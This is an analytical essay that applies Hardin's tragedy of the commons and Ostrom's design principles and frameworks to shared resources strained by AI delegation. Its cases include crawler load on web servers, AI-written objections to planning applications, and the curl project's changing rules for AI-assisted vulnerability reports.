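# Commons governance and AI delegation: Hardin, Ostrom and shared resources eroded by individually controlled AI

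## Hardin's tragedy, Ostrom's evidence and delegation to AI

A commons is a resource that many people use and none of them controls alone, such as a pasture, a fishery or a river that irrigates several hundred farms. Researchers who study commons governance try to explain why some groups ruin such a resource while others keep it productive for centuries. They mostly study common-pool resources, which are hard to exclude users from and which leave less for others when one person uses them.

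Garrett Hardin and Elinor Ostrom set the terms of the debate over commons governance. Hardin, an American biologist, argued in 1968 that users who are free to take what they like from a shared resource will destroy it. Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, spent decades studying cases in which users had organised and the resource had survived. Their disagreement now also applies to AI. People and firms delegate work to AI systems that act on their behalf, and each may benefit while the things they all rely on deteriorate.

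### The herder's sum

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) asked the reader to picture a pasture "open to all". Each herder considers what one more animal would be worth to him. He keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin puts at nearly +1. All the herders share the harm from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, then another, and every other herder does the same.

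In an invented example, ten herders share the pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner 100 but does 150 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 15, and comes out 85 ahead. The other nine also lose 15 each, so the group is down 50. If all ten herders add a cow, each gains 100 from his own and loses 150 from the damage done by all ten, which leaves him 50 worse off than if nobody had added one. Still, a herder who alone held back would have been a further 85 worse off.

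With n herders, a private gain b and a total damage c, a herder adds the cow whenever b is greater than c/n, and the group loses whenever c is greater than b. The trap therefore covers every act whose damage lies between b and n times b. With ten herders and a gain of 100, that means any damage between 100 and 1,000. With a thousand herders the upper limit is 100,000, so individual herders in a larger group have reason to do far more damage for the same gain. If the damage is less than b, there is no tragedy, because the cow earns more than it destroys. Hardin's own figures, taken literally, make the damage almost exactly equal to the gain. His argument depends on the pasture already being close to its carrying capacity, and he acknowledges that open grazing may work for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the numbers down.

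Hardin offered two remedies. The first is private property, because a single owner of the whole pasture would bear the whole loss of 150 and so would not add the cow. The second is laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. These are for things nobody can fence, such as air and rivers, where the same calculation leads people to put waste in rather than take grass out. He summed up his politics as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". The essay's real subject was population growth, and Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. He argued that people who respond to a plea for small families leave fewer descendants than people who ignore it, so restraint would die out over generations.

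### Ostrom's objections

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) did not dispute Hardin's arithmetic but objected to others using it as a basis for policy. She first considered government control. She models the pasture as a game between two herders. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If both graze as many animals as they can sell, each earns nothing. If only one limits his herd, he loses 1 and the other earns 11. A herder therefore gains 1 by overgrazing whatever his neighbour does, so both overgraze and earn nothing. If a government fines every overgrazer 2, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour yields 9 instead of 11. Herders then earn more by limiting their herds, so both do and each earns 10.

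The fine works perfectly because the inspector in this version sees everything and costs nothing. Ostrom then let the inspector make mistakes. Suppose he punishes an overgrazer with probability y and a restrained herder with probability x. On her payoffs, restraint is the better choice only when y exceeds x by more than one half. An inspector who is equally likely to err with either kind of herder must be right more than three times in four, or the herders go back to overgrazing. Central control can therefore save a pasture, but it requires information that a distant agency may not have, and somebody has to pay for the agency.

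Ostrom's deeper objection was that analysts who applied the model to real pastures assumed that herders could not change their situation. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects whom a district attorney holds in separate cells, with no way to change the terms they face. Herders who live in one village, however, can talk, agree on a limit, watch one another and punish cheats. Ostrom and her colleagues later found in the laboratory that talk alone reduces overuse.

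Hardin's pasture is also open access, meaning that nobody has the right to exclude anyone or to set rules of use. Under common property, a defined group owns or controls the resource together and sets rules for it. The word "commons" had covered both. Thirty years later, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) largely conceded the point, writing that the weightiest mistake in his essay was leaving out the word "unmanaged". But he then divided managed commons into socialism and private enterprise, with no category for a village that manages its commons itself.

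Törbel, in the Swiss canton of Valais, is such a village. Its farmers own their fields and gardens privately and their high summer pastures in common. In 1483 the villagers signed articles setting up an association to regulate the pastures, forests and waste land. The articles gave no grazing rights to outsiders who merely bought land in the village. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because the cows all went up to the herdsmen together and had to be counted anyway, since each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it sent. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. The anthropologist Robert Netting, on whose fieldwork Ostrom drew, found that the rule was still in force in the twentieth century and that the land had kept its productivity.

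Valencia, on the Spanish coast, had a harder problem, because water there is scarce and medieval farmers were ready to fight over it. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, some of which were already old. When the river runs low, as it usually does, the water passes down each canal and every farmer takes what he needs as it reaches his gate. He may not waste any, and if he isn't ready when it arrives, he waits for the next round. The farmers of each canal elect a syndic, who must himself farm land on it. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the Apostles' Door of the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers and decide on the spot, and the syndic whose canal is involved stays out of the decision.

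Surviving books of fines give some evidence of how well such rules held in Castellón, an irrigated district with much the same institutions. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn. About 200 thefts were recorded for those 25,000 opportunities, a rate under 1 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but the rate would still be low if there were four times as many. The fines were a few pennies at most. Ostrom thought this sensible, since harshly punishing a normally honest farmer for a theft in a desperate week breeds resentment.

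All this looks a lot like coercion that the people affected have agreed to. Hardin and Ostrom are closer on that point than textbooks suggest, but they disagree about who can write and enforce the rule.

### Eight regularities and how they held up

Ostrom looked for specific rules that the long-lived cases had in common and found none. In Valencia the right to water goes with the land, while in the Japanese mountain villages she also studied, the right to cut fodder belongs to the household. The cases did share more general features, which she set down as eight "design principles". In her terms, an appropriator is anyone who draws units from the resource, in person or through an agent. Appropriation is the taking of those units, and provision is the work that creates or maintains the resource.

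1. Clearly defined boundaries: everybody knows who may take from the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Congruence: the rules on taking suit local conditions and match what users have to contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: the people who check on the resource and its users answer to the users, or are users themselves.
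5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
7. Recognition of the right to organise: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
8. Nested enterprises: where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

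Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's design principles against twenty years of fieldwork by other researchers. They coded 91 studies covering 77 separate cases and scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The unsupportive studies were mostly theoretical. Nine abstract papers averaged 2.33, while detailed case studies averaged 3.85. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles scored slightly higher than the 60 written to assess them, which suggests that the support did not come from researchers finding what they were looking for.

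For each case, the reviewers asked whether the community had managed the resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split principles 1, 2 and 4 into two parts each. A case counts as support for a principle if the community succeeded with the principle present or failed with it absent.

| Principle, as coded | Cases | Present among successes | Present among failures | Supportive cases per unsupportive case |
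|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Boundaries of the user group | 63 | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1B. Boundaries of the resource | 42 | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 30 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2B. Benefits proportional to contributions | 22 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. Collective choice | 49 | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| 4A. Monitors are present | 63 | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
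| 4B. Monitors answer to users | 38 | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 36 | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 42 | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| 7. Right to organise | 51 | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 51 | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it, and all but nested enterprises passed the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. Thirteen of 20 failed communities had nested layers of organisation, and 13 of 20 had a government that left them alone, so neither feature distinguishes successful commons from failed ones very well. But only one failed community in nine had monitors who answered to the users. Two forests in Nepal show why such monitors might matter. In Jylachitti, the villagers hired, paid and supervised the guards themselves. In Dhulkhel, the local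 authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no part in supervising them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

Cox and colleagues left five principles unchanged and reworded three, dividing each in two. They divided the first into boundaries around the users and boundaries around the resource, and the second into fit with local social and environmental conditions and proportion between what users get and what they put in. They divided monitoring into watching the users and watching the condition of the resource, with monitors accountable to the users in both cases. The table divides monitoring differently, so it has no separate score for monitoring the resource. The evidence for that practice comes from individual studies. In one comparison of four American oyster fisheries, the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable.

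Ostrom warned from the start against reading the list as a set of instructions. She called it "quite speculative" and declined to say that the principles were necessary conditions. She had also picked her long-lived cases because they had endured. The review could add failures to the comparison, but it could not establish cause and effect. For example, a study of 95 community forests in India found that those with a guard were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Most of the 77 cases gave no information on several principles, so the number of cases changes from row to row and these data cannot show how the principles work in combination. The list also omits factors that matter. Bardhan's survey of 48 irrigation communities in south India, for example, found less cooperation where the farmers had closer links to towns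 and markets. Cox and colleagues recommend a probabilistic reading, in which a commons with these features is more likely to last.

They were also unsure about size. Their evidence came from communities, and they said plainly that they had no empirical answer for anything larger.

### When the user is an AI system

AI delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system that acts for a particular person or organisation, called its principal. A firm that lets an AI system choose its suppliers is delegating, and so is a person who asks one to read ten web pages and report back.

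*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that remains even if AI systems obey people. It argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve human beings tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. In the United States, wages have taken around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so an economy that ignored human wants would soon run out of workers and customers. If AI does the work, the economy no longer depends on people in this way, and their deliberate influence weakens too. A strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens have representation. In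 the paper's account, people eventually lose the ability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and this can happen even if no AI system plots against them. The paper says that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent it.

Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower than a rival that does without it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to be replaced by those who give in. Like Hardin's herder, the firm keeps the whole gain, here the saving from delegation, while everyone shares the loss, here of human influence. The firm's position is worse in one respect, because a herder who doesn't add the extra cow gives up 85 but is still a herder, while a firm that holds back may not survive. That is closer to Hardin's argument that people who limit their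 breeding are gradually replaced by the descendants of those who don't.

This argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms, not a measurement, and individual links can be doubted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that the account by Kulveit and colleagues, like similar ones, assumes AI will keep advancing without interruption. If progress stopped before AI could replace most human work, people would still be needed and would keep much of their leverage. The narrower worry about shared resources depends less on that assumption, because AI already in use could erode those resources.

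Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and act together to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because the companies that gain from automation will use their wealth to sway politics and public opinion. Commons research is a natural place to test that answer, because it studies the same incentives, in which each person's sensible choice harms the group, and it has a long record of real outcomes. Some groups did notice and act, others did not, and fieldworkers recorded what distinguished them. The pessimism is too strong if those distinguishing features can exist among people who act through AI, but if delegation removes them, the pessimists have a better case than they have yet made. There is reason to take the second possibility seriously. Checking on a neighbour in Valencia took almost no effort because the next farmer in line was already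 standing at his gate, waiting for the water, and a farmer who sends an agent is not there to watch.

The test uses three resources. The first is the open web, the pages that people publish for anyone to read and that AI systems now read on their users' behalf. The second is professional expertise, which people gain largely by doing work they might now delegate. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in a skill as soon as they believe a machine will take it over, even before the machine can. The third is trust, especially trust in strangers. None of these is much like Hardin's pasture. Reading a web page does not use it up, and a surgeon's skill grows with practice, so it is unclear whether these are common-pool resources at all.

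## Which of the eroded goods are common-pool resources

Two properties decide whether something is a common-pool resource. Excludability is how easily its owner or its users can keep other people from benefiting. Subtractability is how far one person's use reduces what is left for others. Economists long sorted goods into private and public ones, but combining the two properties gives four kinds. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom 2003) illustrates them with everyday examples.

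| | Use leaves about as much for others | Use leaves less for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Excluding people is costly** | Public goods: a sunset, common knowledge | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries |
| **Excluding people is easy** | Toll goods: day-care centres, country clubs | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers |

Both properties come in degrees, and *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) argues that they depend on the technology and institutions of the time. An essay that anyone can open online is a public good, but it becomes a toll good if the publisher puts it behind a password.

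### Stock, flow and a Sri Lankan beach

The stock is the resource system, such as a fishing ground or a bridge. The flow is what the system yields in each period, such as tons of fish or crossings. Ostrom (1990), in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons*, points out that people share the stock but not the units they take from it. A fish caught by one boat is no longer available to others. A renewable stock lasts as long as people take no more, on average, than grows back. The benefits of upkeep, however, are shared, because a repaired canal serves every farmer on it, including those who did not help repair it. Maintaining a common-pool resource therefore invites free-riding, as providing a public good does.

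Appropriation problems concern who takes how much of the flow, when, where and with what equipment. Provision problems concern the stock. On the supply side, people do too little to build or maintain it, as when farmers let a canal silt up. On the demand side, they take so much that they damage it. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker's *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* gives the example of groundwater basins on the Californian coast. If people pump out too much water, sea water seeps in and the basins can no longer hold drinking water.

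Their main example of an appropriation problem is a fishing village in Sri Lanka. In the early twentieth century the villagers worked about 20 beach nets in rotation. A net cost roughly three times a household's yearly income, so eight men owned each one, and a single share brought in 1/160 of the annual catch. If a man left his share to two sons, each got 1/320. If one son instead helped build a twenty-first net, each brother had 1/168. An extra net added little to the catch, so most of what the brothers gained came from the other villagers' shares.

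In 1933 the government of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) passed a law that limited the number of nets and allowed outsiders to own shares, but it did not enforce the limit. A new road and an ice factory opened up the market, fish prices rose by about 400 per cent, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. In 1971 there were 100, when 20 to 30 would have been enough, and fishers used each net an average of seven times a year.

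The villagers had run the beach as common property, and the law, laxly enforced, moved it towards open access, though the beach itself did not change. Open access therefore describes the rules in force, not the good itself. It can arise because nobody has managed to claim a resource, as on the high seas, because a government wants everyone to have it, as with books whose copyright has expired, or because an owner has the right to keep people out but cannot do so. Publishers opened much of the web by choice, and some are now in this last position. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, write that technology firms sometimes ignore site owners' access signals, evade rate limits and disguise where their requests come from.

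### Six goods and two tests

Hess and Ostrom prefer to divide information into three parts. A facility, such as a library or an internet archive, stores artifacts, such as books and web pages, and the artifacts contain ideas. The subtitle of their article calls information a common-pool resource, but they accept that one person's use of an idea doesn't reduce anyone else's, so the label fits the facility much better than the ideas. The label needs to be applied just as carefully to the other goods that AI delegation may erode.

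| Good | Is it costly to exclude people? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good | Likely damage from delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server capacity | Yes, when crawlers hide their origin | Yes, when the server is busy | Common-pool resource | Overuse |
| Attention of volunteers and reviewers | Yes, where they undertake to read whatever arrives | Yes, they can spend an hour only once | Common-pool resource | Overuse, then too few people willing to serve |
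| Published text | Yes, while it is open to all | No | Public good | Too little new writing |
| A profession's pool of experts | Yes, firms can hire people whom others trained | Yes, an expert busy at one firm is not free for another | Common-pool resource, although each expert's time is a private good | Too little training |
| Trust in strangers | Yes, honest and dishonest strangers both benefit | Honest use does not, but fraud does | Closest to a public good | Deception |
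| Reliability of signals, such as a well-written letter | Yes, anyone can send one | Honest use does not, but imitation does | Public good | Cheap imitation |

Server capacity is the clearest case. The developers of Linux, a free operating system, publish their code on git.kernel.org. In *Creepy crawlies*, Ryabitsev (2026) reports that 14 of the site's processor cores are at any one time doing nothing but turning code changes into web pages. Crawlers, which copy pages in bulk, use more processing time this way than all the site's legitimate users combined. They don't need to load these pages, because anyone can copy the whole history of the code directly.

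Human readers are cheaper to serve than bots. Wikipedia's network keeps ready-made copies of pages, and according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, these copies often satisfy a person's request but less often a bot's. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, reported that bots accounted for 65 per cent of the foundation's most expensive traffic. Bots can also crowd people out altogether. Maimann (2026), in *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots*, describes library sites that slow down or crash under the load. This is congestion, as on a bridge, because the full capacity is available again once the bots leave, although somebody has had to pay for it.

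Attention runs out in a similar way. In a personal blog post, *AI is a Collective Disaster*, Matt (2026) gives the example of the British planning system, which lets residents object to new buildings. Matt thinks he could write a program in an afternoon that would read every application and object to each in 10,000 polished words. He argues that council officials could not keep up and would stop paying attention. This is a thought experiment, not evidence about what councils now receive. Suppose, for illustration, that officials have 100 hours for letters and receive 50, each of which took a resident an evening to write. They can spend two hours on each letter. If 950 machine-written letters also arrive, they can spend only six minutes on each of the 1,000.

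The extra letters also make a letter's length less informative. An official who received a long letter could once infer that its writer cared enough to give up an evening. Now that is true of one letter in twenty. If the council hired twenty times as many officials, each letter would again get two hours, but officials could still infer very little about a writer from the letter's length. The senders have overused a common-pool resource, the officials' attention, and spoiled a public good, the meaning of a long letter.

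Published text is different again, because an AI system that reads ten pages for its user leaves all ten intact. But the people who write those pages have limited time and need a reason to spend it on writing. Macpherson and Tumadóttir describe the old bargain of the open web as content in exchange for acknowledgement and traffic. A user who is satisfied with an AI summary may give the writers neither. Any resulting loss comes later, when people write fewer new pages.

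A profession's pool of experts has a similar problem on the supply side. A firm that gives routine work to an AI system may train fewer beginners, though it takes no experts out of the pool. Training is costly, and a rival can hire the person afterwards, so each firm would rather leave it to others, as a farmer would with clearing the canal.

Trust is the hardest of the six goods to classify. Anyone who lives among trusting people benefits, whether or not they deserve it. Honest dealing need not reduce the trust left for the next stranger and may increase it, while fraud reduces it. Matt gives the example of telephone calls, which people stopped answering when spam meant that calls from strangers were no longer worth answering. Spammers changed what a ringing phone was likely to mean, rather than using up a supply of trust as a herd eats grass.

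### Pollution, or putting something in

Hardin's examples of pollution included sewage, fumes and advertising signs that spoil a view. Low-quality AI text resembles these more than it resembles overgrazing, because the person who posts it adds to a shared resource rather than taking from it. That person avoids the effort of writing or checking the text, and everyone who has to sort through it shares the burden.

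Hardin added that private property, which protects a pasture, can make pollution worse. The owner of a factory beside a stream tends to think he has a right to muddy the water. A publisher who fills his own website with machine-written text of little value is in much the same position, because he owns every page but the harm falls on people who are searching for something else.

Pollution, like overgrazing, can be seen as taking from a limited resource. Ostrom counted the waste that a stream can absorb in a year as one of its resource units, and Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, treat the atmosphere that receives greenhouse gases as a common-pool resource. On this view, a polluter uses up part of the stream's limited capacity to clean itself. The nearest equivalent for text is the work of editors, moderators and careful readers who filter out rubbish, and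 their attention is subtractable.

The comparison with a stream has limits, because a stream can break down biological waste by itself, but a bad web page stays until somebody removes it. Sewage is also always harmful, while some AI text is accurate and useful, so the damage depends on the quality of the text and on whether readers can tell good from bad. Being able to tell matters for training new models too. The older material in the Linux archives is certain to predate AI, and Ryabitsev thinks crawlers want it because that makes it valuable as training data. Copying doesn't use this material up, but nobody can add to it with the same certainty that the text is free of AI writing.

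### What a wrong label costs

Quotas suit resources that are overused. An operator can protect a server by limiting requests per hour, provided it can identify who is making them. Limiting how many people may read an essay has no such benefit, because another reader does no harm. Subsidies or duties make more sense for published text and professional training, which people provide too little of. A government might pay people to write reference works or require firms to take on trainees. Paying for more server capacity does less to relieve congestion, because without limits on access, crawlers can fill the new capacity too, much as fishers on the Sri Lankan beach kept adding nets after there were already too many.

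Neither approach helps when a good's owner has restricted access to it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite research showing that the more valuable content is, the more likely its owners are to withhold it. A closed archive is in no danger of overuse, and a subsidy for new writing won't open it. People who want to read it need workable terms of access.

A planning office has more than one problem, so it might need more than one tool. A cap on objections per household would ration the officials' attention. A small fee might also restore some of a letter's meaning, because sending one would cost something again, but it would burden poorer residents most. The order of repairs also matters, because Ostrom warned that people who fight over the flow may refuse to maintain the stock. For example, grants for volunteer editors may achieve little while machine-written submissions still take up the editors'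 evenings.

### Whether the word still means anything

If "commons" can cover servers, letters and trust, the word may no longer exclude anything. openDemocracy has suggested applying Ostrom's principles to the creation of credit, the structure of firms, the BBC and central banks. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, herself listed corporate treasuries and the Internet alongside forests and grazing lands. Legal scholars have used "commons" to mean anything that people may enjoy without permission, which is nearly the opposite of a Swiss pasture with a written list of members. Calling a resource a commons in such a broad sense would give no reason to expect lessons from Törbel or Valencia to apply to it. Sustaining Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* notes that nobody knows how far principles drawn from fisheries and water apply even to electronic resources that people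 can re-use without limit.

The best reply is that a good can fail the tests. Published text fails on subtractability, and an archive behind a secure password fails on exclusion. Even a resource that passes both may cause no trouble. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker speak of a commons dilemma only when four conditions hold:

1. What one user takes is not fully available to another.
2. More than one user is taking it.
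3. The users' separate choices leave them worse off than they could be.
4. Some coordinated alternative is worth its full cost, including the cost of governing it, and enough people would agree to it under the existing rules for changing rules.

A crawler that visits an idle server at night meets the first two conditions at most. The fourth condition is demanding because it excludes cases where everyone regrets the outcome but a remedy would cost more than it saved. Berge and Kranakis (2011) likewise observe that most things people hold in common cause no noteworthy problems. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker thought that ignoring such distinctions was harmful because governments would then reform arrangements that already worked, or undo rules that users had devised themselves.

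This reply is sound, but if the capacity to absorb waste counts as a resource unit, an analyst can relabel almost any public good that people can damage as a common-pool resource. The test is useful only if the analyst names the unit and shows that one person's use leaves less of it. Processor time and officials' hours easily meet that standard, but it is hard to say what the unit would be for trust.

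## Two frameworks for analysing a commons, applied to open-source software maintenance

Open-source software, code that anyone may read, copy and change, depends on the attention of the people who maintain it. Most projects let anyone report a fault or propose a correction. Somebody has to read each report, and AI systems now write many of them.

One well-documented case is curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and kitchen equipment. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg described a security team of seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week of possible vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that by May 2026 the team was getting more than one report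 a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

Ostrom and her colleagues built frameworks so that researchers could ask the same questions about every shared resource and compare an irrigation canal with a fishery or, as it turned out, a software project. *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) distinguishes a framework from a theory and a model. A framework lists the variables that may matter and the links between them. Researchers build theories within it to predict roughly what happens when a variable changes, and they use models, such as the calculation about ten herders and a cow, to work out those predictions formally.

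### The IAD framework

The Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework centres on the "action situation", any setting in which people make choices that affect one another. A farmer's turn at the water gate is one, and so is the Thursday court in Valencia. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Describe the outside conditions: the physical and technical facts, the community, and the rules that people actually follow, which may differ from the written ones.
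2. Describe the action situation itself, using seven elements.
3. Work out how people in that situation are likely to behave, and with what outcomes.
4. Judge the outcomes by stated criteria, such as efficiency, fairness or durability.
5. Trace the feedback, since a bad outcome may alter the resource or lead people to change their rules.

Each element of the action situation has a matching type of rule.

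| Element | Type of rule | Valencia's canals | curl's security work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Boundary | A syndic must farm land on the canal | Anyone may report a flaw, but only a few trusted people see private reports |
| Positions | Position | Farmer, syndic | Reporter, security-team member, other contributor |
| Permitted actions | Choice | Take water when it reaches the gate, and waste none | Keep at most two proposed code changes open at once |
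| Possible outcomes | Scope | Water goes to land that carries a right to it | Rejection, a plain bug, or a vulnerability at one of four levels of severity |
| Control over the outcome | Aggregation | Syndics decide without the one whose canal is involved | Maintainers decide, and anyone may argue for a reassessment |
| Information | Information | The court hears disputes in the open | Reports of minor flaws are public at once |
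| Costs and benefits | Payoff | Fines of a few pennies | No reward for a report |

Rules also exist at three levels. Operational rules govern daily choices, such as where to send a report. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules, and how. Constitutional rules determine who makes the collective choices. Herders who meet to agree on a grazing limit have moved from the operational level to the collective-choice level.

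At curl, the maintainers have unusual freedom at all three levels, because the project belongs to no company or umbrella organisation. But they have to take account of the CVE programme, which keeps the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The programme lets curl number its own entries but allows appeals, and if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability, somebody else will.

### How curl changed its rules

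For years curl paid a bounty to people who found real vulnerabilities. Suppose the reward is 1,000 and a careful report takes work worth 200. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than one in five. If an AI system can draft the report for 1, reporting is worthwhile whenever the chance is better than one in a thousand. The reporter's calculation leaves out the maintainers' time.

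Stenberg tried other rules before he changed the payoff. In May 2025, curl began asking every reporter whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent in what the maintainers judged to be AI slop (Holwerda, *curl bans “AI” security reports*, 2025). LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, gives Stenberg's account of the results. The question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The bans were a boundary rule that depended on knowing who a reporter was, and the question was an information rule that depended on honest answers.

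The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026. In March it returned to HackerOne, a platform for private vulnerability reports, after taking them for a time on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem from that day. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from changing the payoff rule by ending the reward, because curl had also changed its reporting channel and AI systems were getting better at finding flaws in the same months.

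Volume kept rising anyway. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, reported hundreds of submissions within a few months, all made with some help from AI and most of them accurate. The team could dismiss a false report quickly, but for an accurate one it had to write a correction, find out when the flaw had entered the code, and draft a public notice. If each report takes ten hours of work, seven people sharing three or four a week would each spend about five hours on them. In October 2026 about ten reports a day arrived for several days running, and a full week at that rate would take each of the seven 100 hours.

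A good report takes maintainers' attention but also improves the software, whereas herders who add cows do not usually improve the pasture. It would therefore be wrong to treat all reports as overgrazing. Engineers at Aisle, a security firm that uses AI, found 35 vulnerabilities that curl later published. They also wrote several dozen changes to the code, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). Anthropic, an AI company, found a high-severity flaw that curl published in October 2026, its first of that severity since 2023.

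In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The CVE programme had told them that its rules required a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. They went ahead, reasoning that the programme could number an emergency entry itself, and no emergency arose. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes relief within days and a return to work that the reports had crowded out. Stenberg also feared a backlog of reports in August, but only seven came in the first week (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* newsletter, 8 August 2026).

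The change most relevant to commons theory took effect on 26 October, when the project began asking for all reports of low or medium severity to go on GitHub, where anyone can read them, question the team's judgement or write the correction. Previously, reports had been private while the team worked on them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called the change a survival measure. He accepted that each report would take as much work as before, but hoped that more people would share it. He also accepted some added risk to curl's users, since attackers have slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The team keeps serious flaws private for that reason, but over 90 per cent of recent submissions had been less severe.

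More people did turn up. By 21 November, curl had accepted code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and five newcomers had each contributed ten or more changes. In his newsletter that day, Stenberg wrote that the public reports had given would-be helpers more places to start and that AI tools had helped many of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the year's total includes ten months under the old rule. Newcomers also draw on the resource they add to, because Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work. A month earlier, the project had cut the number of proposed changes one person may have open at once to two. In his newsletter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg complained about contributors who paste in long AI explanations, and he suspected that some did not understand the changes their AI agents had produced.

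A batch of 45 findings from Anthropic's scanning service, which the maintainers had asked to join, tested the new arrangement on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five confirmed vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and three findings that were not bugs. The remaining finding was so wrong that its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had meanwhile changed a scope rule by raising the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which probably lowered the vulnerability count. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. When 25 more findings arrived in early December, the team postponed them all until after its next release, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December 2026.

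### The SES framework

The IAD framework treats the resource as one of the outside conditions, which is awkward when comparing a forest with a fishery, where the biology may explain as much as the rules do. Ostrom set out a framework for social-ecological systems (SES) in 2007 and developed it in *Science* in 2009. It has four main parts: the resource system, the resource units, the governance system and the users, whom researchers later called actors. In a lobster fishery, these are the coastal waters, the lobsters, the organisations and rules, and the fishers. The parts affect one another and produce outcomes, within a wider political and economic setting and alongside other ecosystems.

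Each part contains more specific, "second-tier" variables. In 2009 Ostrom identified ten that field studies had repeatedly linked to self-organisation. She reasoned that users organise when they expect the benefits to exceed the time and effort of making and enforcing rules. The table applies these ten variables to the maintainers' attention.

| Second-tier variable | When self-organisation is likelier | At curl |
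|---|---|---|
| Size of the resource system | It is moderate | Small: a few people handle security |
| Productivity | Users see scarcity, but the resource is not exhausted | Scarce, and near exhaustion before the July pause |
| Predictability | Users can foresee what a rule would do | Low: 18 reports in one day in May, eight in a week in November |
| Mobility of the units | They stay in place | Maintainers can take their hours elsewhere |
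| Number of users | It depends: small groups agree cheaply, large ones have more labour | No limit on reporters |
| Leadership | Some users have skill and standing | Strong: the founder works on curl full-time |
| Norms | Users share standards and trust one another | Strong in the team, weak among strangers |
| Knowledge | Users understand the system and their effect on it | High in the team, uneven among reporters |
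| Importance to users | They depend on the resource | High for maintainers, probably low for many reporters |
| Collective-choice rules | Users can make and enforce their own | Maintainers can, while reporters can only argue |

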